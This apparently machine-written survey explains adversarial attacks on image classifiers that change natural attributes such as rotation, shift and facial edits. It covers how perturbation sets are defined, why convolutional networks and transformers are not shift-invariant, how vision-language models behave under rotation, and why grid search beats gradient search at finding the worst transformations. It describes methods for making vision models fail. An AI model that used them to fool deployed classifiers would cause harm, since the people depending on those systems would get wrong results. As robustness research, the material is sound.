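# Natural attribute changes as attacks on image classifiers: geometric transformations and object-level edits

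## What an attribute attack on an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, object names like "cat" and "truck", or "smiling" and "not smiling". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. An attribute attack makes a classifier fail by changing some property of the picture that a person would ignore when naming its content. The property may be the angle or position of the picture, or the pose, material, background or facial expression of whatever it shows. Attribute attacks are a kind of adversarial example, and research on them uses the vocabulary and many of the methods of that field, which has mostly studied faint computed noise added over the whole picture.

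### Classifiers, loss and adversarial examples

An image classifier f receives a picture as a list of numbers, x. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so x has 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 numbers. The correct label is y. The classifier assigns a probability to each possible label and returns the most probable one.

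The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single picture is minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss over the training pictures is small. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss. The attacker wants a wrong label and uses a high loss as a proxy, because the loss changes smoothly with the picture and so has a gradient to follow, whereas the label changes abruptly.

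Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give the usual two-part definition of an adversarial example. It is a picture x′ that receives a different label from x although the two look alike to a person. The trouble is in the second half, since nobody has a formula for "looks alike". Researchers therefore replace it with an explicit list of the changes they will allow. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, call this the perturbation set S(x), meaning all the pictures that should count as equivalent to x. With S(x) fixed, the attacker's problem is a search:

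maximise the loss L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x).

Everything that distinguishes one family of attacks from another sits in the choice of S(x), and in how hard the resulting search is.

### The pixel ball and the attribute set

The most common choice is the pixel ball. It contains every picture that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value:

S(x) = { x + δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }.

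*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where 255 is the brightest value a pixel can take. A change of 8/255 is very hard to see. A change of 0.3 on MNIST is visible, but the digit stays legible.

The standard way to search the pixel ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned into a general-purpose attack. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small fixed amount η in the harmful direction, and then pulls back any value that has left the allowed range:

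new x′ = Π( x′ + η · sign of the gradient ), where Π is the return to S(x).

If ε is 8, η is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, a pixel with brightness 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A further step would take it to 130, and the projection would return it to 128. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture move like this at once, and their small changes add up to a larger effect on the loss. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that PGD comes close to the highest loss in the ball.

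An attribute is a property of the picture, or of the object in it, that can vary. The attribute vector α is the list of numbers that sets the attributes, and G is whatever produces the changed picture from x and α. The attribute set is then

S(x) = { G(x, α) : α in an allowed range }.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) defines its attack in this form, as finding an α for which f gives G(x, α) a different label from x. In its experiments, x is a photograph of a face, f predicts gender, and α controls eyeglasses, age or skin complexion. Engstrom and colleagues use an α of three numbers, which are a rotation angle of up to 30 degrees and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width.

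Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, point out that the pixel ball fits the same template, with G(x, δ) = x + δ. Here δ has as many numbers as the picture, while a rotation needs only one number and the largest face editor that Joshi and colleagues tried has 13 attributes. The pixel ball is a box that extends a short way from x in all 784 or 3,072 directions. Rotating a digit through a range of angles traces a single curve, which can run a long way from x. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, similarly describe natural variation between real pictures as large along a few directions and negligible along most.

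The set of images produced by attribute changes barely overlaps with the pixel ball. Suppose a white pen stroke with sharp edges on a black background moves one pixel to the right. Along one edge the pixels go from 0 to 1, more than three times the budget of ε = 0.3, so the shifted digit lies far outside the ball even though few people would notice the shift. An experimenter can't simply enlarge ε until the ball includes such images. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues note in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* that image quality collapses before that point.

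### Whether a change keeps the label depends on the task

An attack is meaningful only if the correct label is still y after the change. A change that preserves the correct label is called semantics-preserving. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) states this condition as φ(gx) = φ(x) for every image x and every allowed change g, where φ is the true labelling. Because φ depends on the task, the same change can be semantics-preserving for one task but not for another.

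Digits are the standard example of images whose correct label can change when they are rotated or shifted. A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a classifier that then answers "9" is right. For this reason, *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) leaves all rotations out of its training recipe for photographs of house numbers, but keeps them for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also leaves out sideways shifts for house numbers, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. Whether a change alters the correct label also depends on the task. *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (2018) sorts digits into odd and even, and a half-turn still changes the label of a 6 because 9 is odd. If the task were to say whether a digit is greater than 5, the label would stay the same.

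Researchers usually limit the range of rotation so that it doesn't change an image's correct label, and they set the limit by judgement. Engstrom and colleagues stop at 30 degrees. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) goes up to 90 degrees on synthetic digits but warns that 2 and 5, as well as 6 and 9, become easier to confuse as the angle grows. Robey and colleagues give a general formula for rotation that allows the full circle, which would suit photographs taken from directly overhead but not digits.

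With faces, it is less obvious whether an edit changes the correct label. *Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reasonably treats the extent of a smile as irrelevant to predicting gender. But Niazi and colleagues train a network on the same collection of celebrity portraits, CelebA, to predict whether the person is smiling, and for that network editing the smile changes the correct answer. Other attributes only overlap with the label. In drawing up an alternative list of 20 facial attributes for its attack, *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) excludes eight that were either a classifier's own label or too close to one, including eyeglasses, lipstick, youth and the absence of a beard. Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, allow eyeglasses and age in their attack on a gender classifier. Including attributes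 that overlap with the label inflates the attack's success rate, because some of the "errors" will be cases where a person would have changed their answer too.

Small pixel changes can also alter what people see in a picture. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a procedure for making such changes, and counts one as successful when at least about 70% of a panel agree on a new label. Asking people is the most direct check on S(x), but it is expensive, so most experiments rely on the experimenter's own judgment of which changes are harmless.

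### Changes with a formula and changes without one

Gao and colleagues divide attribute changes into geometric transformations, which move the picture's content by rotation, scaling or shifting, and object-level edits, which change the depicted object or its surroundings but not the class. The distinction matters because it affects whether G can be written as a formula. For a rotation, a known formula computes the changed picture exactly from x and the angle. No formula can turn a photograph of a solemn face into one of the same face smiling, because the photograph does not contain the information needed to work out how much the cheeks rise, the eyes narrow and the shadows move. The same is true of adding snow to a street scene.

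For such changes, someone has to train a learned editor, a generative model that imitates the change from examples. Gokhale and colleagues explain that the attacker needs one because PGD over attributes uses the gradient of the loss with respect to α, which requires a differentiable G. Since the true process is unavailable, they substitute a differentiable approximation.

When a formula defines S(x), the set contains exactly the pictures that the experimenter meant. When a learned editor defines it, the set contains whatever the editor produces, which may include faces that no real smile would produce and omit some that one would. Wong and Kolter measure such omissions by taking a real pair of pictures, before and after the change, and checking how close the learned set comes to the real "after" picture. For a set defined by a formula, this distance is zero by construction. If a classifier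 fails on an edited photograph, the cause may be how the classifier handles smiles or an artefact of the editor, and telling these apart takes extra work.

The kind of change an experiment makes to a picture is separate from how the changed picture is produced. For photographs, geometric changes are usually made by explicit programs and object-level changes by learned models, but there are exceptions to both. Robey and colleagues change the background colour of MNIST digits with a five-line program that takes red, green and blue values and paints every nearly black pixel. Rendered 3D scenes are a larger exception, since a known program can change an object's pose or lighting exactly. Conversely, Wong and Kolter train a generative model to imitate rotation, shift and skew on MNIST because the right answer is known and they can check the model against it. In *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026),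 which compares ordinary classifiers with ones that first predict human-readable concepts, a generator produces both the geometric and the semantic changes.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

The same classifier can have very different accuracy on the same set of allowed rotations, depending on how the angle is chosen for each picture. Average-case accuracy is the share of pictures classified correctly when the changes are random or fixed in advance. Worst-case accuracy is the share still classified correctly after the most damaging allowed change to each picture.

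| Picture | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° | Right at every angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 5, 6 | wrong | right | right | right | right | no |
| 7 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 8 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 9 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
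| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 40% |

Without rotation, the classifier gets nine of the ten pictures right. It is right in 39 of the 50 combinations of picture and angle, so its average-case accuracy for a randomly drawn angle is 78%. Its worst-case accuracy is 40%, because it classifies only the first four pictures correctly at every angle. No single angle brings accuracy below 60%, but the attacker can choose a different angle for each picture and needs only one that causes an error.

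The measured worst case also depends on whether the attacker finds the angles that cause errors. An attacker who tried only −15°, 0° and 15° would cause errors on pictures 8 and 10 and report 80% accuracy. Unless the search covers the whole set of allowed transformations, the reported worst-case accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, so a weak attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

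Researchers disagree about which figure to use. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that the worst case is too severe, because a few rare changes can decide the result, and that the average is too lenient. They propose a tolerance ρ and count a picture as safe unless more than that share of the allowed changes fools the classifier. With ρ at 20%, pictures 5 to 8 in the table count as safe and the score rises to 80%. This seems a sensible measure for a camera that is sometimes mounted crooked. It is less reassuring against somebody who is trying to cause an error, particularly with attributes, because an attacker has only a few numbers to vary and can try many values quickly. Engstrom and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of 2017 classifiers by up to 30%, while a search over a grid of angles and shifts lowered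 the accuracy of their standard CIFAR-10 model from 93% to 3%.

### Are attribute failures milder?

That last figure seems at odds with a common view of attribute attacks. Gao and colleagues write that these attacks reduce accuracy by a limited amount, much less than pixel noise does, especially when the attacker has few attributes to work with. One explanation is that α is short, since an attacker who can change only five numbers has far fewer ways to do harm than one who can change 3,072. Some evidence supports this. Joshi and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger as they gave it more attributes, and the attack in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* succeeded more often, and in fewer steps, with a larger attribute list.

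The small number of values an attacker can change cannot fully explain why attribute attacks seem milder than pixel attacks, because an angle and two shifts are enough to ruin a CIFAR-10 classifier. The allowed range must matter too, and so, plausibly, must the training pictures. A network trained on thousands of smiling and unsmiling faces has had many examples of that variation, whereas upright training photographs include few tilted examples. Some attribute attacks may also look mild because the search was poor or the editor could not produce the damaging picture. Experiments should therefore test whether attribute failures are still milder than pixel failures when the search is thorough, and if so, which of these reasons accounts for the difference.

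## How geometric transformations change an image, and why networks are not invariant to them

Engstrom and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier fail by rotating and shifting its input images. The transformation is a short formula with no learned part, set by one angle and two shifts. It blurs fine detail and cuts off corners, which partly explains the failures. They also occur because the network's output depends on where the content falls on the pixel grid, and because nearly all the training photographs are upright.

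### One pixel under a 30-degree rotation

Rotation, shifting, scaling and shear are all affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Six numbers, usually written as a matrix with two rows and three columns, set any combination of them:

u = a·x + b·y + c

v = d·x + e·y + f

Here (x, y) is a pixel's position in the new image, measured from the centre, and (u, v) is the position in the original image from which that pixel takes its value. For a rotation by an angle θ, a = e = cos θ, b = sin θ, d = −sin θ, and c = f = 0. A shift changes c and f.

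The formula maps positions in the new image back to positions in the old one because, as *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) explains, mapping the old pixels forward would leave some new pixels without a value. For example, if the image doubles in width and height, the old pixels can fill only a quarter of the new positions.

Take a rotation by 30 degrees and the new pixel at (10, 0), ten columns from the centre. Its source is (10 cos 30°, −10 sin 30°), which is (8.66, −5). No pixel sits at column 8.66, so the program mixes the nearest ones, a step known as bilinear interpolation. *Dense Transformer Networks* (2017) writes the weight of the old pixel in column m and row n as

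max(0, 1 − |u − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v − n|),

which is zero for all but the four pixels around the source. In this case the source lies exactly on row −5, so only two pixels count: column 8 with weight 0.34 and column 9 with weight 0.66. If their brightnesses are 0.2 and 0.9, the new pixel gets 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.9 = 0.66.

The six numbers and the interpolation rule fully determine the new picture, which makes the warp an explicit mechanism. The warp also has a derivative. At 31 degrees, for example, the source moves to (8.57, −5.15), and if row −6 holds the same two brightnesses, the new pixel falls from 0.66 to 0.60. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2015) used this property to build warps into neural networks, with gradients that flow back through the interpolation to the transformation's parameters. The slope jumps wherever a source position crosses a row or column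 of pixels. This happens at the angle in our example, where a slightly larger angle brings in row −6 and a slightly smaller one brings in row −4. At these points spatial transformers use a sub-gradient, meaning any slope between the two. Engstrom and colleagues used the same component to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shifts, but following that gradient was a poor way to find the worst rotation.

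### What the warp loses, and how far it moves the pixels

A warp follows a known rule, but it still destroys information. If a picture's columns alternate between black and white, a sideways shift of half a pixel gives every new pixel the average of one black and one white neighbour, and the stripes turn into uniform grey. Shrinking is worse. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) points out that bilinear interpolation uses only four old pixels for each new pixel, however strong the transformation is. If a picture shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces sixteen old ones, and twelve of those have no effect on it.

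Rotation also pushes the corners out of the frame. In a 32-by-32 picture rotated by 30 degrees, the new corner pixel at (15.5, 15.5) has its source at about (21.2, 5.7), well past the last column. For a square picture, the share of new pixels with no source is 1 − 2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ), or about 15% at 30 degrees, and the same share of the old content disappears. The gaps are usually filled with black. Other options are to fill them with a mirror image of the picture, or to place the picture on a larger black canvas before rotating so that nothing leaves the frame. All of these introduce artifacts, since black triangles are rare in photographs and reflection invents content. Engstrom and colleagues show misclassified examples under all three, so the lost corners can't fully explain the errors.

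Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible and removes almost nothing from the image, but it moves the photograph outside the pixel ball, as it does for an image of a pen stroke on a black background. Pixels in a patch of sky may change by only 1 or 2 out of 255, but those where a dark roof meets the sky may change by 90, more than ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8.

### Warps that move each pixel separately

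A flow field gives every pixel of the new image its own displacement. An affine warp is a special case in which six numbers fix all the displacements. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) removes that constraint and lets the attacker choose each displacement separately. The field needs a vertical and a horizontal number for each pixel, and *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) applies the same pair to all the colour channels. A flow field for a CIFAR-10 picture therefore has 2,048 parameters, compared with three for a rotation with a shift and 3,072 for a pixel attack. A flow field for a 224-by-224 photograph has about 100,000.

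With so much freedom the attacker could scramble the picture completely, so Xiao and colleagues add a penalty for distortion and minimise

L_adv + τ · L_flow.

L_adv measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines it as the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the attacker's target label. L_flow is small when neighbouring pixels move together, and τ sets the trade-off between smoothness and attack strength. The attack does not limit how much any pixel's brightness can change. In a human study by Xiao and colleagues, described in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people found the warped pictures closer to the originals than pictures altered by two standard pixel attacks.

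Still, I doubt that this attack exploits geometry the way a rotation does. In the experiments in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, it mostly shuffled pixels within small regions, whatever the value of τ, and did not move whole shapes. I would place it at the edge of the family because, although it is geometric by construction, its 2,048 numbers don't correspond to attributes a person could name, such as angle or size.

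### Why convolutional networks notice a shift

Convolutional networks, for years the standard image classifiers, should in theory ignore shifts. A convolution slides a small filter over the image and records the response at each position, so if the image moves three pixels to the right, the map of responses does too. This property is called equivariance. A classifier needs invariance, meaning that its output doesn't change when the image shifts. Summing each map over all its positions should provide this, because the sum doesn't depend on where the responses are.

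The argument fails for real networks because, to save computation, several of their layers keep only every second response, or the largest of each small group. Zhang (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. A layer that keeps the larger value of each successive pair turns the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal moves by one place, the same layer gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the sum doubles from 2 to 4. The result is guaranteed to stay the same only when the shift is a multiple of the total subsampling factor. That factor is 60 in each direction for InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, and Azulay and Weiss (2018) conclude in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that exact invariance holds for one shift in 3,600.

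In signal processing, this effect is called aliasing. The sampling theorem states that samples fully capture a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A feature detector that fires only when an eye is exactly centered in its window produces a spike one pixel wide, and a layer that keeps every second pixel catches or misses the spike depending on its position. Blurring before subsampling helps. In Zhang's example, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which both sum to 3. But Azulay and Weiss show why blurring can't guarantee invariance in a deep network. In their example, two shifted copies of a signal become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and subsampling, and both sum to 8. If a nonlinear step then sets every value up to 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

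Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and measured how often the predicted label changed in six networks. They did not search for a direction that would change the label, so their figures are average-case. When the picture was an ordinary crop, the label changed for 5% to 14% of photographs, depending on the network. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the label changed for 11% to 29%. They also trained simple classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed these classifiers' predictions less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones, as one would expect if each round of subsampling adds to the problem.

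### Framing habits and training crops

Training could make up for the invariance that the architecture lacks. Networks for ImageNet train on random crops, which show the same photograph at many positions and sizes. Zhang found that training on shifted examples largely works. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without them gave two shifted copies of a picture the same label 88.1% of the time, and one trained with them did so 96.6% of the time.

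Azulay and Weiss argue that what the network learns from crops applies mainly to pictures like those in its training set. Photographers tend to frame the same subject in similar ways. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face near the centre, so a network can reach zero training error even if it is invariant only to shifts within that narrow range. Azulay and Weiss scored each test photograph by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical up to about 30% of the time, even though every picture was cropped by the same procedure as in training. This is good evidence that the network has learned to ignore shifts of familiar compositions rather than a general rule.

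On this account, rotation should be harder for networks than shifting. Random crops move and resize a photograph but never rotate it, and people rarely hold a camera at 30 degrees, so the only tilts in the training set are accidental.

### What vision transformers changed

Most large image models are now vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, add a code for its position, and let every patch exchange information with the others through a step called self-attention. Self-attention treats the patches alike whatever their order, so it does not prevent invariance. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia et al., 2023) attributes the lack of invariance to other parts of the network. A one-pixel shift changes the pixels in every patch and moves the content while the position codes stay fixed. In variants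 that compute attention within fixed windows, the shift also changes how the patches are grouped.

They trained three such models on ImageNet, and the models gave a picture and its shifted copy the same label 86% to 91% of the time. The Twins model's accuracy was 80.57% on unshifted pictures, 79.90% after random shifts of up to 15 pixels, and 62.40% after the most damaging shifts. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) report the same sensitivity in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*. Both groups redesigned the parts responsible and reached 100% label consistency.

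That figure refers to cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. Researchers like them because no pixels are lost at the borders, and *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses them to separate the effect of subsampling from the effect of borders. When a real camera moves, new content enters the frame. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph. They tested whether the label stayed the same under the worst shift within a given distance. They also tested whether the image's nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class, as measured in the network's internal representation, stayed the same.

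| Model | Accuracy | Same label, worst 1-pixel shift | Same label, worst 9-pixel shift | Same nearest neighbour, worst 1-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional, 2015) | 77% | 86% | 70% | 46% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional, 2022) | 83% | 94% | 86% | 66% |
| OpenCLIP (transformer) | 69% | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | 84% | 93% | 84% | 62% |
| AFC (built for cyclic shifts) | 75% | 97% | 88% | 90% |

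The newer models that are more accurate also change their labels less often, but the transformer DINOv2 is no more stable than the convolutional ConvNeXt. Despite training on about two billion captioned images, OpenCLIP is no more stable than ResNet-50, though the comparison is a little unfair because Shifman and Weiss classified its outputs by nearest neighbours and not with a trained final layer. AFC, a convolutional network that is perfectly invariant to cyclic shifts, still changes its nearest neighbour for one image in ten when a shift brings in a single new column of pixels.

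Rotation lowers performance far more than shifting does. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests how well DINOv2's features mark out objects in photographs, scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.762 on unaltered photographs, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter-turn, even though the features were turned back before scoring. A version of the model without position codes did no better, scoring 0.436 after a quarter-turn. This suggests that the drop comes less from the position codes than from the rotated contents of the patches, since the model was trained almost entirely on upright photographs.

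A classifier can also predict the same label for a transformed image while relying on different evidence. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for the image regions that drive a transformer's prediction and found that flipping or rotating the image often moved these regions to a different part of the scene.

### Vision-language models under rotation and scaling

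Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text, and most process the image with a vision transformer. Asking one what a photograph shows turns it into a classifier, but the tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly measure whether the model can tell that an image has been rotated. *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (Anis, Ali and Sarfraz, 2025) found that CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match images with captions, handled descriptions of such changes poorly.

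For *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) collected 350 photographs, discarded any that people could not orient, and asked models whether each had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Human accuracy on a subset was above 97% at every angle. GPT-4o scored 99% on upright pictures, 93% on upside-down ones, 69% at 90 degrees and 19% at 270 degrees. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro could not reliably tell 90 from 270 degrees either. Fine-tuning on rotated pictures improved accuracy on upside-down ones, but any gain at 90 degrees came with a loss at 270.

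A model that misjudges which way a sideways dog is lying could still recognise it as a dog. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) test something closer to invariance. They showed models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half the pairs were true rotations and half showed different content, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

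| Pictures | Angles | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99.5% | 92.7% | 64.6% |
| Cartoons | 90°, 180°, 270° | 98.2% | 90.3% | 60.7% |
| Sketches | 90°, 180°, 270° | 92.3% | 86.5% | 52.8% |
| Printed Latin letters | 10° to 90° | 74.3% | 89.3% | 65.8% |
| Handwritten characters, 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 75.6% | 76.9% | 56.6% |

All three models do worse on sketches than on photographs of the same seven kinds of object. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising the object and have little else to use when a picture contains only lines. GPT-5.2 drops from 92.3% on sketches to about 75% on both sets of characters, but Gemini-2.5-Pro drops only on the handwritten set, and Qwen3-VL-30B scores higher on both sets than on sketches. The angles also differ between the sketch and character tests, so their scores are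 not strictly comparable. The models seldom accepted a false pair but often rejected a true one, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to nearly everything.

Familiarity with the symbols explains the scaling results better than the rotation results. When Qiu and colleagues shrank one character of each pair to between a tenth and nine tenths of its size, GPT-5.2 scored 99% on printed Latin letters and 80% on the 50 scripts, most of them unfamiliar. Part of that gap may come from detail lost in interpolation, since a character at a tenth of its size keeps one pixel in a hundred, and a reader needs less detail to recognise a familiar letter. Under rotation, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on printed Latin letters than on the 50 scripts, which familiarity doesn't explain.

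Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to name the object, and accuracy was close to 100% on photographs and at least 94% on sketches. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the prompt showed the upright picture next to the rotated one and a model could answer from the upright one alone. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models one view at a time. On 68 images whose meaning changes when they are upside down, every model's accuracy was 12 to 19 percentage points lower for the rotated view. However, the set is small, the images are unusual, and the two views may differ in difficulty. There is therefore little evidence on how well these models name ordinary objects under rotation, and the newest proprietary model tested, GPT-5.2, already has stronger successors.

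Vision-language models are still sensitive to tiny geometric changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a broad test of image corruptions, found that spatial changes and resampling were their main weakness. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) isolates one cause. Many of these models choose how to cut a picture into tiles or patches according to its size, so one extra row of pixels can switch the model from four tiles to two, for example. Across seven models and four question-answering benchmarks, a one-pixel resize that caused such a switch changed whether the answer was correct 5.59 percentage points more often than one that didn't. Changing only the tiling also flipped more answers than changing the picture by a pixel under a fixed tiling. In 59.3% of 300 errors caused by the tiling, the model could still transcribe the right answer from the same visual input when the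 prompt told it what to read.

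## Finding the worst rotation, shift and scale

The angles at which a network fails differ from picture to picture, so an attacker has to run a separate search for each picture. Pixel attacks follow the gradient because there are too many combinations of 3,072 pixel values to try them all. An attacker who only has to set an angle and two shifts can try several hundred combinations with little compute, and for rotations and shifts this works far better than following the gradient.

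### Three searches over an angle and two shifts

Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches over the same set of transformations. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for 299-by-299 ImageNet images.

Gradient search is PGD applied to the attribute vector. It starts from a random angle and a random pair of shifts and takes 200 steps, each 1% of the allowed range.

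Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, spaced two degrees apart, and five shifts along each axis, for a total of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations. The attack succeeds on an image if the classifier mislabels any of the transformed versions.

Worst-of-10 tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Like grid search, it needs only the network's outputs, whereas gradient search needs the weights.

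| Accuracy of the standard model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Gradient search lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models about as much as a single random transformation did. It also starts from a random transformation, so its 200 steps added almost nothing on these datasets. Ten random guesses lowered accuracy much more, with a small fraction of the computation.

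On MNIST, rotation and shift together lowered accuracy by far more than the sum of their separate effects. A grid of rotations alone lowered it by 28 percentage points, a grid of shifts alone by under 10, and the combined grid by 73. On CIFAR-10, rotations alone left 24.71% accuracy, shifts alone left 66.17%, and the combination left 2.80%, so the combined loss was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate losses. The same was true on ImageNet.

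### Why the gradient fails here and works on pixels

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss on individual images against the rotation angle and the sideways shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. Suppose the loss on one image has a low peak of 0.5 at 12 degrees and a high peak of 2.3 at −22 degrees, with a valley between them. A gradient search that starts at 8 degrees climbs to 12 and stays there, and the network still gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. A grid search that tests an angle every two degrees includes −22, where that probability is only 0.1. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the slope gives the search no useful direction.

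The angles at which a network fails are also scattered. Engstrom and colleagues rotated 50 ImageNet photographs through a grid of angles and marked every angle at which the network was wrong. The marked angles formed separate patches, so a network can be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 14 and right again at 20. An evaluator who assumes that larger rotations are always harder and tests only the two extreme angles will miss many failures.

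On pixels, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues reached similar losses from 100,000 different starting points. The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. A search for higher loss gets stuck only where every available direction lowers the loss. With 3,072 pixel values to change, some direction usually still raises it, but with one angle there are only two directions to try. The warp also makes the search harder, because the slope of the loss jumps each time a source position crosses a row or column of pixels. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the source of a corner pixel travels about 23 pixels as the angle goes from −30 to 30 degrees, crossing many rows and columns.

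Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, confirmed that gradient search is a weak attack on other networks too. One of their CIFAR-10 models had 92.19% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 88.84% against gradient search and 64.26% against the 775-point grid. They had trained that model on transformations found by gradient search, so the comparison somewhat understates the strength of gradient search. Still, anyone who tested the model only with gradient search would have concluded that it was almost immune to rotation.

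### The odds of random search

How well random search does depends on the share of the allowed transformations that fool the network on a given picture. If that share is p, the probability that at least one of k random tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 20% of the transformations fool the network, an attacker who tries ten at random finds one that works with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. If only 2% do, the probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18. To reach a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs 14 tries in the first case and 149 in the second.

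Engstrom and colleagues counted how many of the grid's transformations made the model misclassify each picture. Most pictures failed on only a few, but a substantial minority failed on 20% or more. The accuracy figures also show that some pictures are more vulnerable than others. A random transformation left the CIFAR-10 model with 60.93% accuracy, so if every picture were equally vulnerable, the share that survived ten tries would be 0.6093¹⁰, or under 1%, but 20% survived. For ImageNet the same calculation gives 1%, against a measured 48%. Because some photographs fail under most transformations and others under almost none, ten tries do a lot of damage but still much less than the full grid.

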